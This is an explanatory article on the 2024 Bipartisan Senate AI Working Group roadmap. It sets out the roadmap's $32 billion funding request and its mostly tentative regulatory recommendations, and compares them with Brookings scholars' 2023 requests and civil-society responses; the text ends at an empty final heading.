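# Brookings scholars' critiques of the 2024 Senate AI policy roadmap

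## What did the Senate roadmap propose, and what did it leave open?

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page "roadmap" for AI policy in the Senate. The group's four members were Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They proposed raising federal spending on AI outside defense to at least $32 billion a year and left nearly all rule-making to Senate committees. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, advised the senators beforehand and commented on the roadmap afterward. Much of the dispute over it, at Brookings and elsewhere, is about whether the senators proposed anything that would restrain the companies building AI or only asked for money and further study.

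### The Insight Forums

Schumer named his three partners in June 2023. He also planned "insight forums" starting that September to supplement the hearings where committees usually gather evidence, the American Institute of Physics reported in its science-policy news.

Nine forums followed between 13 September and 6 December. The first brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation), the Writers Guild and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The other eight each covered one subject: innovation; the workforce; high-impact uses such as lending, housing and health care; elections; privacy and liability; transparency and copyright; AI risks; and national security. More than 150 experts took part, including three with a current or former post at Brookings. The four senators moderated and invited all their colleagues.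 Over 70 came at least once, by Schumer's count in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The press and public could not attend the first session, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*, but the roadmap's appendix links to the experts' written statements.

The roadmap's eight policy sections carry the same titles as the last eight forums. Its appendix summarizes each forum, and the summaries show that agreement was uneven. The AI Working Group recorded that all attendees of the second forum backed a specific level of research spending. Only "some participants" had suggested testing high-impact systems for civil-rights effects before release, and experts "varied substantially" in how worried they were about catastrophic risk. The roadmap, which the senators presented as a list of areas of consensus,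 is accordingly mostly firm about money and tentative about rules.

### Why the roadmap binds no one

The roadmap is a report by four senators, not a bill. In the Senate, the committee with authority over a subject, called the committee of jurisdiction, normally drafts legislation on it. AI falls under many committees, including Commerce, Rules, Armed Services and Homeland Security. "It's the committees that do the legislating," Schumer told the Senate the day the roadmap was released. Any bill a committee drafts must then pass both chambers.

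Congress ordinarily handles a federal program in two separate kinds of law, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide. An authorization sets up the program and defines what an agency may do, but provides no funding by itself. An appropriation lets the agency spend money. A committee could therefore do everything the four senators wanted for a new research program and still leave it unfunded.

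The senators wanted part of the money as emergency appropriations because spending caps applied to fiscal 2024 and 2025. Ambrose (2024) pointed out in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* that the caps would have made a large increase through the ordinary budget very difficult.

### The $32 billion

The AI Working Group encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach, "as soon as possible", funding of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". It set no end date for this funding.

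*Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024), an Associated Press story, instead described at least $32 billion "over the next three years". Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) correctly described the figure as annual. The confusion is understandable, because Schumer mentioned a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" in his speech that day without specifying a period. KPBS's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024), a National Public Radio story, gave the goal as "$32 billion by 2026", which could mean an annual amount or a total.

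The three years probably come from the roadmap's appendix, which schedules $8 billion for fiscal 2024, $16 billion for fiscal 2025, and $32 billion for fiscal 2026 "and subsequent fiscal years". Those three years add up to $56 billion, not $32 billion. If the schedule continued through fiscal 2030, the total would be $184 billion.

Some of this money was already being spent. Ambrose cites government figures showing that federal agencies spent about $3 billion on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal 2023, of which only about $1.8 billion went to work with AI at its core. The senators wanted emergency funds to "fill the gap" between current spending and the recommended level. The gap between current spending and the full $32 billion was about $29 billion a year.

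The senators took the schedule from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners estimated that the government had spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020, and proposed doubling that amount each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* starts with $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and $4 billion in 2023, followed by the three figures that the senators repeated. The commissioners worried that professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, that the country was training too few AI specialists, and that technical and ethical standards lagged behind the technology. They arrived at $32 billion by doubling $1 billion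 five times, not by adding up the costs of specific projects, and NSCAI labels all the table's figures "initial estimates" in a note below it.

The senators kept the number but widened its use. NSCAI had meant it for AI research and development, spread over agencies such as the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The roadmap has twelve priorities for the emergency money, and research across those agencies is only the first. Others include:

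- unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and research;
- repairs to the buildings of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency;
- new computer systems for the bureau that enforces export controls;
- grants to help local election offices with AI and cybersecurity.

The roadmap doesn't give separate amounts for the twelve items, so it's impossible to tell how much of the $32 billion the senators wanted for AI research itself, or for safety. They did include safety, asking for money for AI testing at NIST and for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST housed, and naming transparency, explainability, privacy and security among the research topics.

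On top of the non-defense money, the senators supported defense funding "commensurate with" the threats and opportunities, but they gave no figure. They listed another twelve priorities for defense, from testbeds for evaluating models at the nuclear security agency to autonomous weapons platforms. Ambrose reported that when asked about the amount at the press conference, Schumer guessed that the defense share would be "probably about as large as the non-defense". That is about four times the $8 billion a year that NSCAI had recommended for AI research at the Department of Defense, although Schumer was speaking of all defense spending on AI, not only research.

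### How concrete were the proposals?

On the day the roadmap was released, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the research institute AI Now, said she had seen few legislative proposals in it and "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'", The Hill reported. Frazier's section-by-section analysis, *The Road to Regulating AI* (2024), found the same complaint among many of those who responded to the roadmap. A stronger version of the complaint is that the roadmap contained no concrete proposals on regulation or safety.

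Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. This is a useful start, but their list of new legislation mixes passages where the senators want a law with passages where they want a committee to consider one. One way to distinguish them is to look at the verbs.

The senators do endorse some rules outright. They support a comprehensive federal data privacy law and standards for the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and they encourage committees to write legislation to advance those standards. They ask committees to develop a law ensuring that financial firms use accurate and representative data in their AI models, and another ensuring that existing protections against child sexual abuse material cover images made with AI. They also say that the government must test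 the AI systems it buys. Several of these measures would bind private companies, so the strong version of the charge is false.

The endorsements lack specifics. The most developed one, on privacy, lists five subjects for the law to address: data minimization (collecting no more than a service needs), data security, consumer rights, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. It leaves open which agency would enforce the law, what the penalties would be, whether people could sue, and whether the law would override state laws, so senators with opposite views on all four questions could sign it.

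The senators are more definite when they cite a pending bill. They cite six:

| Bill | What the cited part would do | The senators' wording |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers | "by passing" it |
| S. 3050, section 3 | Order a study of gaps in financial regulation | "supports" |
| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record the effects of automation on jobs | "is encouraged by" |
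| Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) | Let small firms spend federally backed loans on software and cloud services | committees should "clarify" this |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), section 202 | Set up competitions to solve hard technical problems | an example of programs to fund |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | The same | an example of programs to fund |

The roadmap explicitly calls for passing only the first of the six bills. In the parts cited, none of the six would place a duty on companies that build or use AI. They would fund research, gather information or widen access to loans.

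The roadmap endorses specific bills in some passages and suggests further study in others. On the research resource, the AI Working Group wants Congress to authorize it "by passing the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714)" and then to fund it. A committee chair who agreed would know which bill to advance and which program to fund.

The roadmap leaves open whether AI models must be tested before release, which is probably the most important safety question in the document. It says committees should "develop an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement" of such testing. Before testing could be required, someone would have to write the framework, use it to decide which models need testing, and draft a bill, which Congress would have to pass. In the meantime, the senators encourage companies to test their own systems and not to release those that "cannot meet industry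 standards", which leaves both the testing and the standard to the industry.

The liability passage is even looser. The senators encourage committees "to consider whether there is a need for additional standards", or a need to clarify existing ones, to hold developers and deployers accountable for harm to consumers. A committee could do all that the senators asked by considering the question and deciding that neither was needed.

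Social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behavior and treating them accordingly, falls in between. The roadmap asks committees to "consider legislation to ban" the use of AI for it. The wording is as weak as in the liability passage, but the senators do say what the law would do, which shows which way they lean. Their leaning is also visible, though less clear, on a "risk regime", a system of rules that would vary with how dangerous an AI system is. Experts at the forums had proposed sorting systems by the computation used to build them or by their purpose. The senators preferred to sort them by capability, or what a system can do, and asked committees to consider such a regime. They did not say which capabilities should count or what would follow for a system that had them.

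These passages are typical of their sections. All nine recommendations in the transparency and copyright section begin with "consider", "evaluate" or "review". Of the six recommendations that end the section on AI risks, only one asks committees to develop legislation, which would fund or promote research into managing risks. On high-impact uses, the senators state firmly that existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws must apply to AI, but new requirements for transparency or testing would come case by case and "if necessary". Frazier also observes that it is unclear what makes a use "high-impact".

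The roadmap's request for $32 billion uses the word "encourages", which is no stronger than its wording on liability. The request still reads as a proposal because it includes an amount, a source, a list of agencies and a committee that could act on it. Almost nothing on the regulatory side is that specific. Kak's complaint therefore describes the passages on testing, liability and transparency well, but fits those on privacy, finance and child protection less well.

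Schumer rejected the idea that the group was putting off decisions. He said at the press conference that committees had always been "the next logical step" and that he expected a good number of them to produce bills that could pass before the end of the year. He later convened the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. He could also point to the Rules Committee, which took up three election bills the day the roadmap was released. According to Roll Call, one would ban distributing deceptive AI-generated messages about federal candidates, one would require campaigns to disclose AI use in advertisements, and one would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines. The first two contained the kind of binding rules that critics wanted. In the roadmap's section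 on elections, the group does not mention these bills and asks AI companies to put "robust protections" in place before the election.

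## What did Brookings scholars ask for, and what did they say of the roadmap?

Brookings scholars told the senators much more before the roadmap came out than they published about it afterward. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed three forum participants with Brookings titles. Dominique Harrison attended the forum on high-impact uses. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, attended the forum on transparency and copyright. Jessica Brandt, listed as a former Brookings policy director for AI, attended the forum on elections.

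At least one more participant, Renée Cummings, had a Brookings post. The senators listed her only as a professor at the University of Virginia, but she mentioned a nonresident senior fellowship at Brookings in her statement to the forum on AI risks, *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Brookings also published *Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023). Korinek, an economist at the same university, told the senators that making AI safe was "important, but not enough", because the country also had to prepare for advanced AI's effects on work.

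None of them spoke for Brookings. *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI* (2023), a lightly edited version of Brandt's statement, ends with Brookings' standard notice that each publication represents only its authors' views.

### What the scholars asked for in 2023

Harrison, who described herself as a racial equity consultant and co-chair of Brookings' AI Equity Lab, wanted the most regulation. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she argued that high-impact AI should be judged by its material consequences for people and communities, citing hiring, housing and credit as examples.

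Employers increasingly use software that draws on large amounts of personal data to predict who will do well in a job. Citing the legal scholar Pauline Kim, Harrison described three ways this can lead to discrimination. An employer can use the data to discriminate on purpose, an error in someone's record can keep that person from getting the job, or a model can disadvantage a protected group because of how its developers built it. The harm is hard to prove because developers keep their algorithms secret and personnel data is confidential.

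Lenders can discriminate without intending to. After decades of segregated housing, many facts about a borrower correlate with race, and a model that uses them can repeat past discrimination. Harrison saw the same danger in "alternative data", which is information not normally in a credit report. Lenders use it to judge people with little credit history. This can widen access to loans, but some of the new variables may track race or gender more closely than the old ones.

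Harrison therefore asked Congress for a law giving regulators authority over many types of AI systems, with requirements tailored to each application. Federal agencies would draw up regulatory plans with standards bodies such as NIST, and they would need "a clear path to agency rulemaking authority", strong enforcement and effective legal redress for the public. She also called the European Union's approach to high-risk AI "a path the U.S. should continue to explore". That approach requires systems used in important social and economic decisions to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination, and requires their providers to keep records and arrange human oversight. She thought harmonized rules would make later cooperation easier, though she didn't ask Congress to copy the European ones.

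Turner Lee (2023), in *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, made three proposals. The most urgent, in her view, was a standard for telling consumers when a high-risk AI system is making decisions about them. Someone denied a mortgage could then question the basis of the decision. Near the start she urged Congress to "act now", but in the recommendation itself she wrote only that it "should consider" such disclosures. She also suggested a rating system, modeled on the Energy Star label for efficient household appliances, that would show how accurate an AI system is and where it falls short.

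Her second proposal was a formal commission with members from government, industry, universities and civil society. It would develop voluntary guidance for companies and proposals for binding law, and examine whether existing civil-rights rules are adequate for AI. She pointed to the National AI Commission Act, a bipartisan bill from earlier that year.

The third was a "reasonable private right of action", which would let people harmed by AI sue. Turner Lee cited Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after a false facial recognition match, and who had to post a $100,000 bond. She also cited a health care algorithm that used past spending on hospital care to decide which chronically ill patients needed help, and consistently excluded Black patients. She argued that people harmed in these ways often have no clear way to get compensation, and that the threat of lawsuits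 would push developers to look for bias themselves. She left open whether the right would be national or limited to particular sectors, and said the commission could design it.

All three proposals included a request for federal privacy standards, which she called "foundational". These standards would set what data companies may use, including data that reveals a person's race or other protected characteristics.

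Brandt had a different subject. Brandt (2023), in *Statement of Jessica Brandt*, examined how authoritarian governments, chiefly those of Russia and China, could use generative AI to weaken democracies. She described four overlapping risks:

- Deepfakes could produce a damaging fake recording shortly before an election, and robocalls could hold convincing conversations with voters.
- Bulk text could flood the inboxes of members of Congress and give them a false picture of what their constituents want. It would also be harder to detect, because many detection systems look for repeated wording.
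- Propagandists could test many messages and spread the most persuasive. Brandt thought this would especially help China, whose campaigns have at times misread the societies they target.
- People who know that fakes exist may stop believing real evidence, which lets the guilty dismiss it. Brandt noted that this was already happening with genuine images of the war in Gaza.

She thought AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create wholly new ones. She doubted that someone trying to mislead voters about polling instructions would need AI, since a simpler fake might work just as well.

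Her requests were correspondingly modest. She wanted governments, developers and civil society to build norms for responsible use, engineers to keep working on content provenance (records of where media came from), and online platforms to adopt moderation policies. She also asked policymakers to "develop safeguards to protect elections", but didn't specify any or endorse a bill.

### How the roadmap compares with these requests

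The three scholars wrote their statements about six months before the roadmap appeared, so the statements include no assessment of it. The gaps described here come from comparing the statements with the roadmap.

| Scholar | Request in 2023 | Closest passage in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | A law giving agencies broad authority over AI, with rulemaking, enforcement and redress | Committees should consider identifying gaps in existing law and fill them "as needed" |
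| Harrison | Further exploration of the EU's standards for high-risk systems | "Case-by-case" requirements on high-risk uses, "if necessary"; no mention of the EU |
| Turner Lee | Readable disclosures about high-risk AI | Committees should consider a law on transparency, including "best practices" for disclosing AI use |
| Turner Lee | A formal commission with outside members | No new AI commission; the work goes to Senate committees |
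| Turner Lee | A right to sue over harm from AI | Committees should consider whether liability standards need changing and how to enforce them |
| Turner Lee | Federal privacy standards | The senators support a comprehensive privacy law |
| Brandt | Content provenance and platform policies | Companies and committees should advance watermarking and provenance |
| Brandt | Unspecified safeguards for elections | Companies should add "robust protections"; local election offices should get grants |

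The AI Working Group called the roadmap "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals" and limited it to areas of consensus, so the senators didn't necessarily reject a request that is missing from it. The four of them may only have failed to agree on it.

The gap between what a scholar asked for and what the roadmap offered is probably widest for Harrison. The senators agreed with her that civil-rights and consumer-protection laws must apply to AI, and they wanted regulators to have the information needed to enforce those laws. For finance and health care, they also wanted the agencies to have the right tools. But they didn't ask Congress to give agencies new rulemaking powers over high-impact uses, which was the main request in her statement.

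They also leaned toward a different way of deciding which systems need rules. Harrison wanted regulation to depend on a system's effects on people, whereas the senators preferred a risk regime based on what a system can do. A simple formula that scores prospective tenants has almost none of the capabilities that worry people about the most advanced models, yet it can keep a family out of a home. A regime based on capabilities would probably not cover it, leaving only the case-by-case requirements that the senators thought might not be necessary. On housing, the roadmap only asks committees to "investigate the opportunities and risks".

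The roadmap makes no recommendation on hiring software, Harrison's first example, or on facial recognition. The senators do ask committees to review whether further uses of AI should be "either extremely limited or banned", and a committee could consider facial recognition as part of that review.

The roadmap met only some of Turner Lee's requests. The senators endorsed a privacy law outright, which is the closest they came to meeting any of the firmer requests. The lack of a commission matters because she had wanted people from outside government to help draft proposals. The Insight Forums brought together many of the same groups, but only to give advice. Committees could still recommend a right to sue, since the senators asked them to consider how any liability standards would be enforced. In the liability passage, however, the senators wrote of harm to "consumers", a word that fits a rejected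 borrower better than someone the police arrest by mistake.

Turner Lee had also warned the senators about watermarks, the hidden signals that mark media as AI-generated. She wrote that researchers had defeated every available method and had inserted false watermarks into other material. She accepted that watermarks might still be useful as one tool among several. The senators asked for "effective" watermarking of election content without defining the term.

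The roadmap comes closest to Brandt's requests, partly because she asked for so little legislation, but it addresses only part of the problem she described. Its request to companies concerns "objectively false" content, which includes a fake recording of a candidate. However, a flood of letters from invented constituents need not contain any false claim about the world, and neither does a message that propagandists have tailored to one group's fears. The elections section also omits foreign governments, her main concern, and requests protections for "the upcoming election", although Brandt had told the senators that elections are not "the start or endpoint" of these operations.

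### The TechTank episode

Brookings' only publication devoted to the roadmap appears to be an episode of *TechTank*, the biweekly podcast of its Center for Technology Innovation. Turner Lee and her co-host Darrell West, who directed Brookings' Governance Studies program, discussed the roadmap on 28 May 2024, 13 days after its release. Brookings doesn't appear to have published a transcript, though it has for other episodes, such as *How DOGE is using AI in government*. The hosts' own judgments therefore have to be taken from the audio rather than from written material about the episode.

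Brookings' *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024), the episode's web page, opens with three summary points. The first two are the $32 billion a year and the aim of staying competitive with China. The third is that the plan "faces criticism for allegedly favoring industry interests and lacking sufficient protections against AI harms".

This third point reports criticism by other people, whom the summary doesn't name, and the word "allegedly" stops short of endorsing it. It is the point most easily mistaken for a Brookings critique. Many people had criticized the roadmap by then, and Miller and Hendrix (2024) had collected reactions the day after its release in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. West and Turner Lee may have agreed with the critics, and Turner Lee's 2023 requests make that plausible in her case, but the summary isn't evidence that either did.

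Two other notices for the episode don't mention the criticism. *What to Make of the New AI Roadmap* (Turner Lee and West, 2024), posted under both hosts' names on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, repeats the longer description from the Brookings page but omits the three summary points. TechTank's *What to make of the new AI Roadmap*, the listing on the podcast's audio host, mentions only a discussion of "opportunities and challenges".

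The Brookings page also makes the roadmap sound firmer than it is. It describes the roadmap as a blueprint "aimed at regulating artificial intelligence", but the senators left most regulation for committees to consider. It describes them as "advocating" for export controls on advanced AI systems, but they requested a framework for deciding "when, or if" such controls should apply. They were firmer about enforcing existing export controls, which the writer may have had in mind. The page is right that they supported a national privacy law.

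The summary point about money is also misleading because it presents the $32 billion as a means "to address risks like discrimination, job displacement, and election interference". The senators' funding list includes grants for election security, and some of its education and workforce programs might help people whose jobs AI replaces, but discrimination isn't on the list. The senators addressed it in a separate passage, where they acknowledged that "some have concerns" about AI's unequal effects and encouraged committees to explore them.

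The episode's title is slightly inaccurate in referring to the "Senate's Bipartisan Commission", because the AI Working Group was not a commission. Someone who knew Turner Lee's 2023 statement could easily take the title to mean that she had got the commission she asked for.

### What Turner Lee was still asking for in 2025

On 17 September 2025, Turner Lee testified on the future of AI before a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. The House hearing record lists her as the minority witness, meaning the panel's Democrats had invited her. She told the members she was testifying in her individual capacity.

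Turner Lee's review of federal AI policy covered President Biden's 2023 executive order, his administration's "AI Bill of Rights" and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but not the roadmap. She did repeat several of her earlier requests. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, Turner Lee (2025) told Congress that people deserve to know how AI systems gather their data, what decisions those systems make and how much say people have over the outcome. She again asked for action on data privacy. She also wanted humans to oversee automated decisions in a way that others can audit, and "greater enforcement power" to protect consumers' civil rights.

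Her argument about existing law had become more pointed by 2025. The United States relies largely on older statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to protect people from discriminatory AI. The senators' section on high-impact uses also relied on existing law. Turner Lee worried that the agencies enforcing these statutes were losing their independence and funding. One of her examples was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which told lenders in 2023 that they must give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal even when they use a complicated AI model. Such guidance does little if the bureau can't afford to enforce it. She asked Congress to give such agencies enough funding and staff who understand AI.

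She also defended the states, which her 2023 statement had barely mentioned. By her count, 38 states had enacted over 100 AI measures since January 2025. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer and dropped it, but the AI Action Plan still discouraged federal AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules. Turner Lee asked Congress to reconsider that policy. Broadband Breakfast's account of the hearing, *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025), opened with her warning.

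The main sections of the testimony don't repeat her requests for a commission or a private right of action. The remedies she described came from public officials. In one case, the Massachusetts attorney general had obtained $2.5 million from a student loan company over an automated lending model that allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students. With federal agencies under pressure and state laws under threat, she may have thought it more urgent to defend existing enforcement, so the omission is weak evidence that she had given up on private lawsuits.

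In 2025, her position on research funding was close to that of the four senators. She told the House members that the administration had cut more than $1 billion in research investments, and she cited a 31% overall reduction in computer science funding. AI was exempt from the cuts at the National Science Foundation, but researchers expected it to gain little while related fields shrank. She asked Congress to restore the money.

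## How did other civil-society groups respond, and how does Brookings compare?

Other organisations published far more about the roadmap than Brookings scholars did. Miller and Hendrix gathered 20 statements for the news site Tech Policy Press and found civil-society reactions "almost uniformly negative", with some exceptions. Their collection leaves out several groups that welcomed the roadmap, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Bipartisan Policy Center, so the overall response was somewhat warmer than they found. Critics also disagreed about the $32 billion in proposed spending, which some saw as part of the problem and others supported while objecting to the lack of rules.

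### Civil rights

The senators acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that hurts one group more than another, whether or not anyone intends it. In a statement that Miller and Hendrix collected, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that there was already plenty of evidence of such harm. Tenant-screening software, for example, can attach an eviction or criminal record to the wrong person with a similar name, and these errors harm Black and Latino renters most. The ACLU wanted the law to require audits, notice when AI is used in decisions about people, and the withdrawal of any system whose discrimination can't be fixed.

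Venzke also objected that the senators backed more money for military and intelligence AI with almost no mandatory safeguards for surveillance, border searches or lethal force. The senators did ask committees to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, but an assessment would not itself create any requirements.

Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. The count is right if it includes "biased", but it leaves out a passage that addresses bias without using the word, where the senators say AI should not violate existing antidiscrimination laws. Overton thought the weak language signaled to companies that key senators cared more about deepfake ads against politicians than about people losing jobs, homes and loans. But the senators proposed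 no binding rules on deepfake ads either.

Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the roadmap "completely devoid" of substantive recommendations on civil rights. That is a slight overstatement, since the senators wanted a law requiring financial firms to use representative data. But they proposed nothing like the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act, which would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, require testing for bias before and after release, and give people a right to an explanation of how AI affected them.

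### Who would get the money?

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run AI Now, warned that the $32 billion could further concentrate power in "AI infrastructure providers", the companies that supply computing for AI. A university team with a federal grant to train a model needs chips and cloud computing, and a handful of firms dominate both markets. West told Hendrix (2024), in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, that the money would very likely benefit the few companies that already dominate AI.

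Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, found the senators' failure to mention market concentration "deeply disturbing". She was nearly right about the omission. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to address the difficulties startups face and wanted a study of laws that affect companies' ability to compete, but did not discuss the power of the largest AI companies. She was wrong to say that the senators mentioned regulation only to warn against it, because they endorsed a privacy law.

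Whether the money would entrench large firms depends on what it buys. Repairs to NIST's buildings and grants to election offices probably wouldn't entrench them. The National AI Research Resource is harder to judge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had told the senators that it would make competition fairer, because only a few players can afford to build AI. He and AI Now could both be right, since the resource would let more researchers in, but the companies supplying its computing power might still collect much of the money. Kak and West said they would look for assurances against this, which the senators had not given.

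Some forum participants had doubts about spending. Matthew Biggs, president of a union that represents engineers and other technical workers, attended the national security forum, where technology companies urged the government to "make big bets on AI". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported that Biggs called for strict oversight of the "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" involved.

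### Closed doors and delay

Kak and West also wrote that the Insight Forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" by diverting momentum for regulation into a closed, industry-dominated process. About a week after the roadmap came out, AI Now and 12 other groups, including Color Of Change, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Open Markets, published a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). The groups thought it "futile" to analyse the roadmap in depth, so they linked to 206 existing resources under eleven headings, from racial justice and immigration to competition and climate change, and asked Congress for enforceable laws on each.

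Their evidence of industry influence was mostly about access. They reported that 41% of forum participants had ties to the technology industry, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. The mix of participants varied widely between forums. By Miller's count, about 60% of those at the first forum came from high-profile technology companies. Five of the 15 people at the workforce forum represented unions, while the 21 attendees at the national security forum included only two civil-society groups and one union.

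Some attendees may also have had more influence than others. Several people at the forum on high-impact uses told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time. Schumer thought the forums were balanced. In his floor speech, which Senate Democrats published, he said that civil-rights and labor leaders had sat next to industry leaders and that the participants had challenged one another.

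The shadow report overstated what the forums ignored. It listed AI's effects on the environment among the subjects "entirely left out of the conversation", but Miller lists environmental risks among the topics of the high-impact forum. The senators also recommended surveys of data centers' energy use, though they were concerned about energy costs and competition with China and did not mention climate change in that passage.

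Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended the first forum, also objected to the secrecy, calling closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The four hosts wanted an "unvarnished discussion", and people may well speak more freely without cameras, but outsiders can't check what was said.

Nasser Eledroos of Color Of Change asked in the interview with Hendrix why Schumer had waited until after the roadmap to urge committee chairs to advance bills, when he could have done so after the first forum. What Rounds told reporters when the last forums ended in December 2023 gives some support to the idea that the forums delayed legislation: "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in". But in June 2023 Schumer had said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy and keep holding hearings, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress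 out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023), and they were free to draft bills in the meantime. The forums may have slowed legislation, but lobbying and campaign donations are weak evidence that anyone meant them to.

The best defense of the forums is that they were meant to educate senators and find agreement, not to write a bill. Chris Lewis, president of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, called the education "incredibly important" because senators who don't understand a changing technology will make mistakes when they regulate it. In Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who attended the first forum, called the roadmap "a guidance document" from a bipartisan group and thought specific legislation unlikely in an election year. She still faulted the senators for not engaging more with the use of AI in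 criminal justice.

Schumer had encouraged people to expect more than guidance. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, he said the senators were working "to develop comprehensive, bipartisan AI legislation". Critics who complained that there was no bill were holding him to that goal.

### Catastrophic risk

Groups worried about the most extreme dangers of AI split over the roadmap. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic risks, published *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, said that "the roadmap has no destination" and that Senate leaders had produced no draft legislation after a year of listening. All four senators had in fact sponsored a bill, S. 3050, in October 2023, but Miller's summary of it lists only studies, reports and a rewards program for finding software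 flaws. The center's own model bill would create an office authorized to collect information about AI's dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another advocacy group, called the roadmap "an important step forward". Its director, Eric Gastfriend, was impressed that the senators had covered emerging threats as well as current harms. Like Green-Lowe, he wanted legislation to follow soon, so the two disagreed mainly about whether a broad agenda counted as progress. The senators supported more money for NIST's AI work, which Gastfriend's group had campaigned for, but they didn't propose anything like the office Green-Lowe wanted.

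Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, thought the senators had taken extreme risks too seriously. He liked their plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects, but objected to possible new export controls and to the idea of classifying powerful AI systems as the government classifies nuclear secrets. In his view, these provisions addressed "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". The senators had only asked committees to work out when, if ever, such measures would be justified, which Green-Lowe thought was too little.

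Roll Call reported that the roadmap "made no mention of extinction risks". The word "extinction" is absent, but the senators mention "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction and ask committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how dangerous it would be. On biological weapons, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she liked the senators' focus on capabilities. She would have added a request to clarify who is liable when a model with certain biological capabilities causes harm.

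### Groups with mixed verdicts

Public Knowledge welcomed the roadmap's support for a privacy law and its attention to deepfakes of ordinary people. Lewis, who had attended the forum on privacy, also credited the senators with raising bias and discrimination, a more favorable view than the ACLU's. In Public Knowledge's statement, he listed three gaps: too little on competition, nothing on fair use (the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying), and no plan for an expert regulator of digital platforms.

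Access Now, another digital-rights group, praised the roadmap's call for data minimization but said the roadmap lacked the "necessary teeth" to prevent harm. Like Turner Lee in 2023, it also warned against treating watermarks as a complete answer to election fakes. It later signed the shadow report.

Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights grew more critical of the roadmap over time. On the day of its release, she called it "a first small step" and welcomed the bipartisan agreement, but said the focus on industry overshadowed real harms. She later told Roll Call that the senators had "missed an opportunity" and focused "almost solely" on investment that would bolster Big Tech.

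Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, called the roadmap's emphasis on innovation understandable. He credited the senators with treating privacy, safety and the elimination of racial bias as part of innovation instead of as obstacles to it. He mainly asked whether Congress would now restrain AI companies.

### The case for restraint

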